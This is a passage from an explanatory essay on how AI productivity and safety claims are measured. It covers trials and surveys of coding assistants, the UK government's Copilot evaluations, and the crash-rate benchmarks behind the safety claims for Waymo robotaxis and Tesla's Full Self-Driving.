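Cui and colleagues ran randomised trials of coding assistants on the ordinary work of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large American company. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), developers completed 26% more tasks on average, or about 21% less time per task if they worked the same hours. Junior developers gained the most, while senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing. The effect also varied by employer. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration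 in the Agentic Coding Era* reports that weekly pull requests, the batches of code that developers submit for review, rose by 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture.

These trials took place in real jobs, but they counted output in units whose size the developers controlled. A developer using an AI tool may split one task into three pull requests, which raises the count even though the work is the same.

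### METR's 2025 trial

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, designed a trial to avoid both problems. Becker and colleagues recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They paid the developers $150 an hour. Each developer listed real jobs, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether the developer could use AI for each job. Because the developers had defined the jobs in advance, they could not make themselves look more productive by splitting jobs up.

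When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now several generations old. They completed 246 jobs, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The effect is

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1

On average, jobs took 34% longer when AI was allowed, before any adjustment. By chance, those jobs were slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. After adjusting for the forecasts, the researchers estimated that AI made jobs take 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

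The developers thought the opposite, expecting beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24% and estimating afterwards that it had done so by 20%. Specialists in economics and machine learning predicted cuts of 39% and 38% respectively. The developers were reasonably good at telling long jobs from short ones (the correlation between forecast and actual time was about 0.6), so their mistake was specifically about AI.

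The trial also relied on times that the developers recorded themselves. But writing down that a job took 90 minutes is much easier than estimating how long it would have taken without AI. And if the developers' belief in AI had affected their logs, it would probably have made the AI jobs look shorter. As a further check, screen recordings showed that with AI the developers spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing instructions, waiting and reviewing the AI's work. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.

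Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five:

- Developers were too optimistic about AI and used it where it did not help.
- They already knew their projects extremely well.
- The projects were large and complex, averaging over a million lines of code.
- The AI's output was often unreliable.
- The AI lacked knowledge about the projects that nobody had written down.

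The researchers call this analysis speculative, since 246 jobs are too few to test each explanation separately. They also warn against generalising, because their result is compatible with large time savings on new, small projects, in unfamiliar code, or with better models later.

### Why METR's second trial failed

By August 2025, many developers had begun to use coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can complete whole tasks with little supervision. METR started a new trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February 2026 that, with AI allowed, tasks took 18% less time for the returning developers (from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

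METR warned that these data were unreliable, but people citing the numbers did not always repeat the warning. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, complained that online posts were presenting the result as an 18% productivity boost. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes the estimate for the original group as "essentially unchanged", although it had moved from 19% more time to 18% less.

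METR worried mainly that some developers and tasks were missing from its data. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Suppose AI would cut working time by 10% for eight developers and by 60% for two others, an average of 20%. If those two refuse to join, the trial will find a saving of 10%.

Developers who joined could still hold back jobs, and 30% to 50% of the developers told METR that they had. One said he avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. Suppose that each of the eight remaining developers has ten jobs of equal length, and that AI halves the time for two of them and does nothing for the rest, so each developer saves 10% overall. If they all withhold those two jobs, the trial will find no saving. That result would be correct for the jobs included, but the average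 saving across all ten developers' work is still 20%.

When developers abandon jobs after the random assignment, the two sets of completed jobs are no longer comparable. One developer finished none of the jobs for which AI was not allowed. If people give up on the longest jobs when they can't use AI, the average time without AI falls and AI looks less useful. Adjusting for forecast times corrects this only to the extent that the forecasts explain which jobs people abandon.

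Agents also made working time hard to record. A developer might spend five minutes instructing an agent, work on something else for forty, and then check the result. The logged time could be anything from ten minutes to an hour, so the error could bias the estimate in either direction. METR also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to do tedious work by hand.

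METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true saving. That holds if developers are right about which jobs AI helps with, and in 2025 they were badly wrong about its average effect. A blogger's reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), gives some support to METR's view. It found a speed-up of 6% across all jobs and 12% on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The jobs that developers withheld from the experiment may have gained more still. Withholding them would bias the estimates downward, the reverse of the site selection bias in the Opower trials.

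In a progress report the same month, METR (2026) wrote that the new data suggest recent models "cause material acceleration" for developers. The two intervals alone do not justify a claim that strong. METR also based its belief in a speed-up on conversations with participants, who may have been as mistaken as those in the first trial.

### Comparing one model with another

One way around the refusals is to give everyone AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of working time to make the same program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

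No participant had to work without AI or could withhold a task, so both kinds of selection disappear. But the study compares a newer model with an older one, so it does not measure how much time either saves over working by hand. It also has the same weakness as GitHub's experiment, since it covers one task with an easily measured result. METR describes the study as a pilot.

Another METR project, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was accelerating research across a whole company, measured by the speed of model improvement rather than hours saved. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimated pace ranges from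 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers cannot fully check the reasoning.

### What workers say about their own speed

Surveys are cheaper than trials and don't require anyone to give up AI tools. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 programmers, researchers, managers and other technical workers how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. Median answers for how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

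Both answers can be honest. Suppose a researcher spends an hour using AI to build an interactive chart that would have taken two days by hand. She worked many times faster, but she would never have bothered with the chart without AI, so her project may have barely advanced. METR recommends that AI companies ask staff about value, or ask managers, who may give less biased answers.

Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and the heaviest AI users may have been the most likely to reply. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them, and judged that both had overstated their gains.

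Surveys usually show larger gains than experiments do, but the two are hard to compare because most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later, when the models were better. METR knows of only one study that both surveyed and measured the same people, its own 2025 trial.

Converting the results to the change in time per task makes the differences easier to see:

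| Study | What it compared | Change in time per task |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's experiment, 2023 | Copilot with no Copilot, on one exercise | 56% less |
| Cui and colleagues' trials | Coding assistant with none, counted in tasks completed | about 21% less |
| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | AI allowed with AI banned, on jobs defined in advance | 19% more |
| METR, late 2025, returning developers | The same, but with many jobs withheld | 18% less |
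| METR, late 2025, new developers | The same, but with many jobs withheld | 4% less |
| METR survey, 2026 | Own work with AI and an imagined version without it | 67% less |
| METR pilot, November 2026 | Newer model with older model, on one task | 45% less |

Better models account for some of the spread, but no two rows have the same comparator, tasks and way of measuring time. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) reviews research on coding assistants. The studies it covers used 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes, and a typical study used only five of them.

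### Code written and work finished

Faster work on single tasks does not necessarily mean that a company produces more. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used the work records of 718 companies between January 2021 and March 2026. They compared changes in output at companies that adopted AI tools with changes over the same period at companies that had not yet adopted them. Agents raised the number of lines of code by 30% and the number of pull requests by 23%, but the number of finished pieces of work rose only slightly, and that increase was not statistically significant. The data rule out a rise of more than 12%.

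The extra code had to wait for human review. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers commented more, and a larger share of the code needed revision. The researchers found no sign that finished items had become bigger, which would have hidden a real gain. Comparing early and late adopters is less secure than random assignment, but nobody had to volunteer for a trial, and the company-wide totals include tasks that developers might have withheld from METR.

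Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar narrowing among developers. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180%, the number of projects by 50% and the number of software releases by 30%. More apps reached the popular app stores, but downloads and user reviews did not rise to match. A vendor could truthfully quote any of these numbers, although the largest rise in coding activity is six times the rise in releases.

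Chen and Stratton found no significant change in total employment among companies that adopted agents, and could rule out a fall of more than 2.9%. Their estimate for engineers alone is much less precise, and a fall of up to 13.8% remains possible.

### Twenty-six minutes a day

The British government has made one of the most widely quoted claims about AI in office work. Between October and December 2024, 20,000 civil servants in 12 organisations received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs (not to be confused with GitHub Copilot). The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that participants saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year.

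The estimate of time saved comes from a survey near the end of the trial. Users chose how much time Copilot saved them each day from ranges that ran from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The analysts took the middle of each range, counted the top one as 60 minutes, and averaged the answers. The report calls the trial an experiment, but it describes no comparison group without Copilot, and nobody timed any work. The report does say that the savings are self-reported.

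Only 7,115 people answered, about 36% of those with a licence, and they seem to have been keener on Copilot than the rest. Only 2% of them had never used it, whereas roughly one in five licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days, according to usage data. If those who did not answer saved no time, the average over all 20,000 would be about 9 minutes a day. The true average is probably between 9 and 26 minutes, provided that respondents judged their own savings correctly.

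Later accounts of the number left out these qualifications. In the written statement *AI in Government* (UK Parliament, 2025), ministers described the trial as having "a robust methodology". Microsoft restated the 26 minutes as nearly two weeks a year for each person and "a significant productivity boost when scaled across the public workforce".

One of the 12 organisations, the Department for Business and Trade, ran its own evaluation of the same tool over the same months, with 1,000 licences. About 70% went to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK*. The evaluators used diaries, interviews, observed exercises and usage data. Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost* reports that about 300 participants agreed to let the department analyse their data.

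The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) found small time savings on most tasks, with the largest on written work. Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) reports that scheduling and making images took longer with Copilot than without it. Some of the extra time was spent correcting poor output, and some on tasks that staff took on only because they had the tool. The evaluation found no evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive. Staff in a control group without Copilot had noticed no improvement in the colleagues who had it.

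A department can save time without an observable gain if staff spend the spare minutes on longer emails or extra checks, or have a less hectic day. A small pilot could also miss a real gain, because a policy official's output is very hard to measure. The department's lack of evidence for a gain therefore does not rule one out, or contradict the staff who felt that they had saved time. But it does undermine the inference that saving minutes produced a "productivity boost".

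A third evaluation, at the Department for Work and Pensions, reported time savings of 19 minutes a day among 3,549 staff over six months (Markson, 2026, *Copilot trial*). The trial covered only central office roles, not frontline staff such as those in Jobcentres, so the figure should not be extrapolated to the whole department.

### Fixing a baseline before the tool arrives

The government had advice on how to run a better evaluation before the Copilot trial began. Frontier Economics' *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024) came out a month earlier, in August 2024, as a supplement to the Magenta Book, the Treasury's manual on evaluating government programmes. Under the guidance's nine principles, officials should plan the evaluation as early as possible, set out how they expect the tool to work and what could go wrong, and consider a randomised trial before any weaker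 method. Evaluators should also describe the comparison group clearly, allow for changes to the tool, and check whether effects differ between groups of people.

The guidance suggests three ways to randomise. Officials can randomly choose who gets the tool, or who gets it first. The Government Digital Service could, for example, have issued half its licences in October and half in January, and compared the two groups in the meantime. Officials can also give everyone the tool but encourage only a randomly chosen group to use it, through training or reminders.

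Encouragement suits workplaces where people would refuse to give up AI, as METR's developers did. Suppose 80% of the encouraged staff use the tool and 50% of the others do, and the encouraged group spends on average 3 minutes less on a standard report. The extra 30% who use the tool account for the whole difference, so it saves them an average of 3 / 0.3 = 10 minutes per report. This assumes that the training affects the time only by getting people to use the tool. If the training also teaches people to write shorter reports, the estimate will be too high. The estimate also applies only to people who use the tool because of the encouragement, and those who would never do without it may gain more.

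The guidance recommends collecting baseline data before the roll-out and recording exactly what "business as usual" involves. For an AI office assistant, that could mean noting how long staff take to draft a reply to a member of the public, how many replies they send and how often a manager returns one for correction. Without such records, evaluators can only ask staff to imagine their work without the tool, and METR's 2025 trial showed that such guesses can be far off.

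A baseline is useful even when officials can randomise because, as the guidance points out, it makes the estimate more precise and so allows a smaller trial. In METR's study, the forecasts that developers made for each job before random assignment served the same purpose. Without them, the estimated slowdown would have been 34% instead of 19%.

People can change their behaviour as soon as they hear that a tool is coming. If staff put off writing up their meetings until the licences arrive, output in the weeks just before will be unusually low and the tool will look better than it is. The guidance therefore advises collecting baseline data before news of the tool could affect the outcomes.

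Frontier Economics admits that some baselines are hard to define. An AI tool may do something nobody did before, such as summarising every meeting, so there is no earlier timing to compare. Other work is too subjective to measure easily, and fast roll-outs leave little time to prepare. The guidance advises evaluators to decide what they most need to know, use data the organisation already collects, and find out what they can recover afterwards. Calendars and case records may still show how many meetings people held or cases they closed before the tool arrived, but seldom how many minutes an official spent on a draft.

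## Crash records of self-driving cars

Nobody randomly assigns trips to self-driving cars, so researchers judge their safety from crash rates. They divide an automated fleet's crashes by the miles it drove and compare the result with a benchmark, the crash rate of human drivers. The benchmark is used to estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had on the same trips. Researchers have better records for driving than for office work, since police file crash reports and governments estimate how far people drive. But neither source was designed for this comparison, and researchers' choices in combining them can double or triple the apparent benefit.

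The two best-known sets of crash figures are for very different products. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs robotaxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver watches the road and remains responsible.

### The RAVE checklist

Researchers from universities, insurers and self-driving companies met in Washington in January 2024 to discuss how to make these comparisons fairly. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) gives fifteen recommendations based on that discussion. RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation. Four of the paper's fifteen authors worked at Waymo.

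| Area | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Quality and validity | Match the crash and mileage data for the two groups; aim for accuracy but, if in doubt, understate the system's safety; prefer outcomes that researchers can measure directly; adjust the data where this overcomes a limitation; quantify uncertainty |
| Transparency | Cite every data source; describe both sets of data; describe the deployment; document each step of the analysis; state the limitations |
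| Interpretation | Build on earlier research; ask specific questions; draw only the conclusions that the design supports; take care when extending results from minor crashes to severe ones; give rates as crashes per distance |

Comparisons between self-driving cars and human drivers usually change most when researchers match the two sets of data, starting with what counts as a crash. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies to report crashes involving automated cars. Until June 2025 this included almost any contact that caused damage. Human benchmarks usually come from police reports, and people don't tell the police about roughly 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that injure someone. Comparing all of a robotaxi company's reports with police records would therefore make its cars look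 far more dangerous than they are.

Whether a vehicle was towed can be a misleading measure of crash severity, even though it seems objective. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, counted 791 crashes in federal reports on automated driving systems (ADS) in which only the automated car was towed, against 159 in which the other vehicle was. Operators have a car towed if it cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight.

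Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. Robotaxi companies count crashes per vehicle, so the benchmark must count crashed vehicles as well. Nationally, the rate of crashed vehicles is 1.8 times the rate of crashes, so using the crash rate as the benchmark makes robotaxis look almost twice as bad by comparison.

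The checklist advises reporting crashes per mile instead of miles per crash, because the same gain in miles per crash can mean different reductions in the crash rate. In its example, one system drives a million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and another drives 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both gain 250,000 miles per crash, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark and the second has 50% fewer.

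### How to build a benchmark

An automated system can have a lower crash rate than people without being any safer, because the two drive in different places. Suppose both crash once per million miles in cities and 0.2 times per million miles on highways, but the system drives 90% of its miles on highways and people drive 30% of theirs there.

| | Share of miles in cities | Share on highways | Crashes per million miles overall |
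|---|---|---|---|
| System | 10% | 90% | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 |
| People | 70% | 30% | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76 |

The system looks 63% safer, although handing it every trip would not prevent a single crash. To remove the illusion, analysts work out how often people would crash if they drove the same mix of miles as the system:

benchmark = Σ *wᵣ* × (*Cᵣ* / *Mᵣ*)

Here *Cᵣ* is the number of human-driven vehicles that crashed on road type *r*, *Mᵣ* is the number of miles people drove there, and *wᵣ* is the share of the system's miles on that road type. In the example, the benchmark becomes 0.28 and the benefit disappears. The method works equally well for parts of a city, but it requires crash and mileage data for each part.

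Waymo's analysts start from state police records and mileage estimates for the counties where its robotaxis operate. They keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles. They then weight the human crash rate in each small area by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. This weighting can change the human benchmark substantially. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, describe a robotaxi service in San Francisco whose early test area had fewer human crashes per mile than the county average. Once the service covered the whole county and followed demand, its proper benchmark was over 30% above that average.

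People crash more often late at night, but Waymo's adjustment cannot account for time of day because the mileage estimates are annual averages.

### Waymo's own figures

According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its staff analyzed the crash records using methods they had published in peer-reviewed journals. They count crashes regardless of who was at fault and classify each one by the worst injury to anyone involved.

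| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Benchmark | Relative reduction (95% interval) | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85 to 99) | 0.20 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77 to 85) | 1.32 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79 to 85) | 3.10 |

Waymo shows its own intervals as error bars on charts. The intervals in the table account only for chance in the number of Waymo crashes (about 3, 80 and 183, based on its published totals) and treat the benchmark as exact.

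Serious crashes are rare among human drivers too, so the 95% reduction avoids about one serious crash every 5 million miles. Carscoops' September headline, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026), included only the relative figure.

For the injury figure, Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are not reported to the police and raises the benchmark to account for them. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction would be 74%. Waymo does not adjust the benchmarks for airbag deployments and serious injuries, which probably understates its advantage slightly.

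The relative reduction also varies by city, mostly because human drivers' injury rates do. Waymo's injury rate is 0.67 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.56 in Phoenix, while the human benchmarks are 6.71 and 1.95, so the reductions are 90% and 71%. By type of crash, the reduction is largest at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. It is smaller for rear-end collisions, with 88 against an expected 169.

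Some of the reduction in injuries may come from empty seats. A car with a human driver always has somebody in it who can get hurt, but Jang found that 52% of the driverless cars in reported crashes were unoccupied. Somebody was injured in 28% of the driverless-car crashes Jang compared and 66% of the human-driver crashes. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised the 28% to 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and airbag crashes fell as much as injury crashes. This is good evidence that empty cars don't explain most of the result, but it doesn't show how much of the 82% reduction applies to passengers.

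Waymo also pools data from every version of its software and hardware since the service began. It argues that separating them would leave too few crashes to compare, and that recent versions account for most of the miles. With more than 270 million miles, it could probably now report the latest year separately.

### An outside check

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, read self-driving car companies' descriptions of 736 crashes between 2021 and 2024 (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). For each crash, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known company name. They answered yes or maybe for 22%.

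Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. Allowing only for chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes, the reduction is between about 60% and 76%. The 68% figure is smaller than Waymo's 82%, but it covers an earlier period and includes crashes in which nobody was hurt.

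IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) also gives results by city. Waymo's cars crashed 76% less often than human drivers in Phoenix, 71% less often in Los Angeles and 35% less often in San Francisco, but 4% more often in Austin. Collision Repair Mag reports that Waymo drove only about 555,000 miles in Austin during the study. At the overall human rate, people would have about two crashes over that distance, so the Austin figure is very weak evidence of how Waymo compares with human drivers there.

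Teoh and colleagues used crash and mileage totals for whole urban areas as their benchmark and did not weight them by where Waymo drove. If Waymo's cars in San Francisco worked mainly in the busiest districts, the benchmark there was too low and the study understated their advantage. That probably explains only part of the difference between the 35% advantage in San Francisco and the 76% advantage in Phoenix.

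The IIHS study's analysis is independent, but Waymo supplied the mileage and the operators wrote the crash descriptions. Jang had a language model apply a similar test to the descriptions of 512 crashes for which the company had named a police agency elsewhere on the form. The model judged 240 of them not worth reporting to the police, almost always because the description didn't mention the police. Researchers who rely on the descriptions alone are therefore likely to miss some of the robotaxis' reportable crashes.

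### Mileage that companies do not publish

Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other robotaxi company publishes enough mileage data. A crash count is hard to interpret without the miles driven, just as a count of harmful chatbot replies is hard to interpret without the total number of replies. Jang partly avoided this problem by comparing the mix of crash types instead of the crash rate. The share of crashes that involved only one vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on the definitions used. This is consistent with Waymo's figures, but the mix doesn't show how often cars crash. If a company's cars had every type of crash twice as often as human drivers, their mix would be the same.

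Scanlon and Kusano's paper on building consensus, written entirely by Waymo staff, recommends that every company release its mileage by area and more detail on its crashes. It also recommends that companies publish their benchmarks and planned outcomes before the miles are driven, and fix the reporting period before any analysis, much as economists do with a pre-analysis plan. The paper calls for outside researchers to have access to the data and reports that work has begun on an international standard based partly on the RAVE checklist.

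These proposals would suit Waymo, which already publishes most of this information and has good results. They are still sound, because a company with worse results would have to publish theirs too.

### Which human driver to compare with

A benchmark built from all local crashes includes drivers who were drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Waymo defends this benchmark as the right way to measure a change from the status quo, and says nobody has the mileage data to build a good local benchmark for sober drivers alone. Police may record that a driver in a crash was drunk, but nobody records how many miles drunk people drive.

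Waymo's advantage seems large enough to hold up against a somewhat stricter benchmark. If drunk and distracted drivers accounted for half the injury crashes in the benchmark but hardly any of the miles, removing them would lower it from 3.77 to about 1.9 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 64% lower. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo also compared Waymo's cars with newer human-driven cars, which have better safety equipment. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars in general, and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021.

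David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative said in early 2026 that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver (Tech Brew, 2026). The IIHS study and Waymo's weighting by area partly address this objection, but neither matches trips by time of day or compares robotaxis with the taxi drivers they may replace.

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. *Better Than Whom?* (2026), an article in the newsletter Changing Lanes whose author favours driving automation, describes how Waymo and its supporters presented the crash as evidence of safety, arguing that a human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed. Phil Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that the right comparison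 is with a careful and competent driver, who would have slowed down on seeing a crossing guard and double-parked cars.

The newsletter Changing Lanes largely sympathises with Koopman but discusses four problems with holding robotaxis to the standard of a professional driver. Nobody has defined in advance how careful a machine should be in each setting, so after any crash a critic can say it should have been more careful. The explanations that regulators demand after crashes could also become rules that keep robotaxis out of busy streets. The newsletter gives less weight to the complaint that nobody asks human drivers for such a detailed account of their decisions. The fourth problem, which it finds the hardest to dismiss, is that holding robotaxis back until they meet the higher standard leaves more miles to drivers who may be drunk or tired. It proposes firm rules for obvious hazards such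 as school zones, and full disclosure after other crashes.

The choice of benchmark depends on the claim. If Waymo says that its service reduces injuries in a city, the right benchmark is the average driver there, because the cars mostly replace ordinary driving. If it says that its cars drive as safely as they should, an average that includes drunk drivers is far too low a standard.

### Tesla's comparison with the average American driver

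Tesla has made larger claims for Full Self-Driving (FSD), a system that still needs a driver. In July 2025 its chief financial officer said that a car using FSD was ten times safer, and in November its chief executive, Elon Musk, showed shareholders a chart with "85% less crashes". Reuters (2026) investigated both claims in May and asked 11 traffic safety researchers to review the method. Ten called the result misleading marketing.

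Tesla counts a major collision when a car automatically reports that an airbag or similar device has deployed. For the "U.S. average", Tesla divides a federal estimate of the miles driven by the estimated number of vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle was towed away. Many crashes that require a tow truck do not set off an airbag, so the U.S. average includes many milder crashes that Tesla's own count leaves out. Tesla says the federal database it uses for this average is the one closest to its own measure. But Reuters found that the same database has a category for airbag crashes. When a former NHTSA statistician compared airbag crashes in both groups, Tesla's tenfold advantage fell to about threefold.

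Reuters and Koopman raise further objections that would shrink the threefold figure:

- **Age of the cars.** The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle 12.8, so many of the other vehicles lack automatic emergency braking and similar equipment.
- **Type of road.** Until November 2025, Tesla's figures included Autopilot, a simpler system intended for highways. Tesla now separates highways from other roads, but the federal data have no matching split, so it estimates one from the crashes of manually driven Teslas. As Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, points out, it also does not define "highway" clearly.
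- **Choice of driver and trip.** People who use FSD may be more careful or live in places with better roads, and they can turn it off when traffic gets difficult.
- **Missing crashes.** Tesla counts a crash only if FSD was on at the time or in the five seconds before, whereas NHTSA uses 30 seconds. A very severe crash can also destroy the equipment that would have reported it.

A more basic problem is that Tesla's figures compare people driving without FSD with people who use FSD and can take over at any time to correct its mistakes. Even if the figures were accurate, they would not show how safely the system would drive alone, which is what matters for a robotaxi.

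Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA in June 2026 whether it had checked any of these claims. In their letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), they object to the mismatched crashes, the older cars, the five-second window and the lost reports. Most of their argument comes from Reuters and Koopman, so the letter adds more political pressure than new evidence. They also complain that NHTSA doesn't require companies to report mileage, and that only Tesla regularly redacts details of its crashes. They asked NHTSA to collect mileage, road types and the data behind any public claim about safety.

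### Tesla's comparison within its own fleet

Tesla replies that its case does not depend on the US average. It calls the comparison between Teslas using FSD and Teslas driven manually "the most direct and statistically valid" one. This comparison avoids the mismatch between counting airbag deployments and counting tow-aways, and removes much of the difference in age, but it shows a much smaller benefit than the comparison with the US average. By Koopman's reading of Tesla's November 2025 figures, cars using FSD went 8.9 million miles between major collisions, and manually driven Teslas with modern safety features went 5 million. On those figures, cars using FSD had 44% fewer major collisions per mile, a difference of about 0.09 per million miles.

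Tesla gave more detail when it sought approval in Europe. Tesla's *Article 39* reports that, on arterial roads in North America, cars using FSD had 69% fewer major collisions than manually driven Teslas with safety features. They had 50% fewer on urban collector roads and 40% fewer on local streets. Separating the types of road prevents the illusion in the invented example above. Tesla admits that it did not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, any of which may affect when drivers turn FSD on. It describes the results as associations, not as estimates from a randomised experiment.

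The five-second window may matter even more here, because a crash outside it may be counted as a manual-driving crash. Suppose that over equal distances there are 10 crashes with FSD and 14 without, a 29% reduction. If 2 of the 14 happened within 30 seconds after a driver took over from FSD in a dangerous situation, moving them to the other group gives 12 crashes each and no reduction. Tesla could test this by publishing its results with both five-second and 30-second windows. A stronger test would be to randomly encourage some owners to use FSD, for example with free trials, and compare their crash rate over all their driving with that of other owners.

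### What zero crashes can prove

An automated fleet that is no safer than human drivers may still have no serious crashes by chance. Waymo (2026) reported in June that its cars had driven more than 5.4 million miles in Atlanta without a crash causing serious injury, while a typical driver would have had about 1.2 such crashes over the same distance. If Waymo's cars were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, there would still have been about a 30% chance of no such crash.

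When no crashes have been recorded, statisticians use the rule of three to estimate an upper limit on the crash rate. If the true rate is *λ* crashes per million miles and crashes happen independently, the chance of none in *n* million miles is e^(−*λn*), which falls to 5% when *λn* is about 3. After *n* million miles without a crash, one can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/*n*.

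By the end of June 2026, Waymo reported no serious-injury crashes in three cities, and a reduction of 100% in each.

| City | Million miles | Benchmark per million miles | Crashes expected at the benchmark | Upper limit on Waymo's rate (3/*n*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.15 | 10.1 | 0.04 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.17 | 3.6 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.22 | 1.9 | 0.35 |

In Los Angeles, the result rules out a reduction smaller than about 70%. In Austin, the upper limit is just below the benchmark, and would equal it under a slightly stricter two-sided interval, which uses 3.7 instead of 3. In Atlanta, the record is compatible with a rate about 60% higher than that of human drivers. A count of zero can also be provisional, because Waymo classifies an injury as serious only after obtaining the police report, and lists the crash as "unknown" until then.

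Tesla's evidence for Europe includes 793,000 miles driven by its own test drivers in eight countries without a collision "due to FSD (Supervised) performance". By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 3.8 per million miles. Manually driven Teslas in North America have about 0.2 major collisions per million miles, so even a system 15 times as dangerous could have produced this record. The claim also excludes any collisions that Tesla attributed to other causes.

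Comparing death rates takes far more miles. Americans had 1.20 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2024, so a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that its rate is lower. If it had one death, it would need about 400 million miles in total. These distances are only a rough guide, because the national rate counts people killed on all types of road, while a proper benchmark would count vehicles involved in fatal crashes on the streets where the fleet drives. Waymo has published such benchmarks but does not yet report a separate result for deaths, saying it has driven too few miles to detect a difference.

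## What machine learning papers and model documents report

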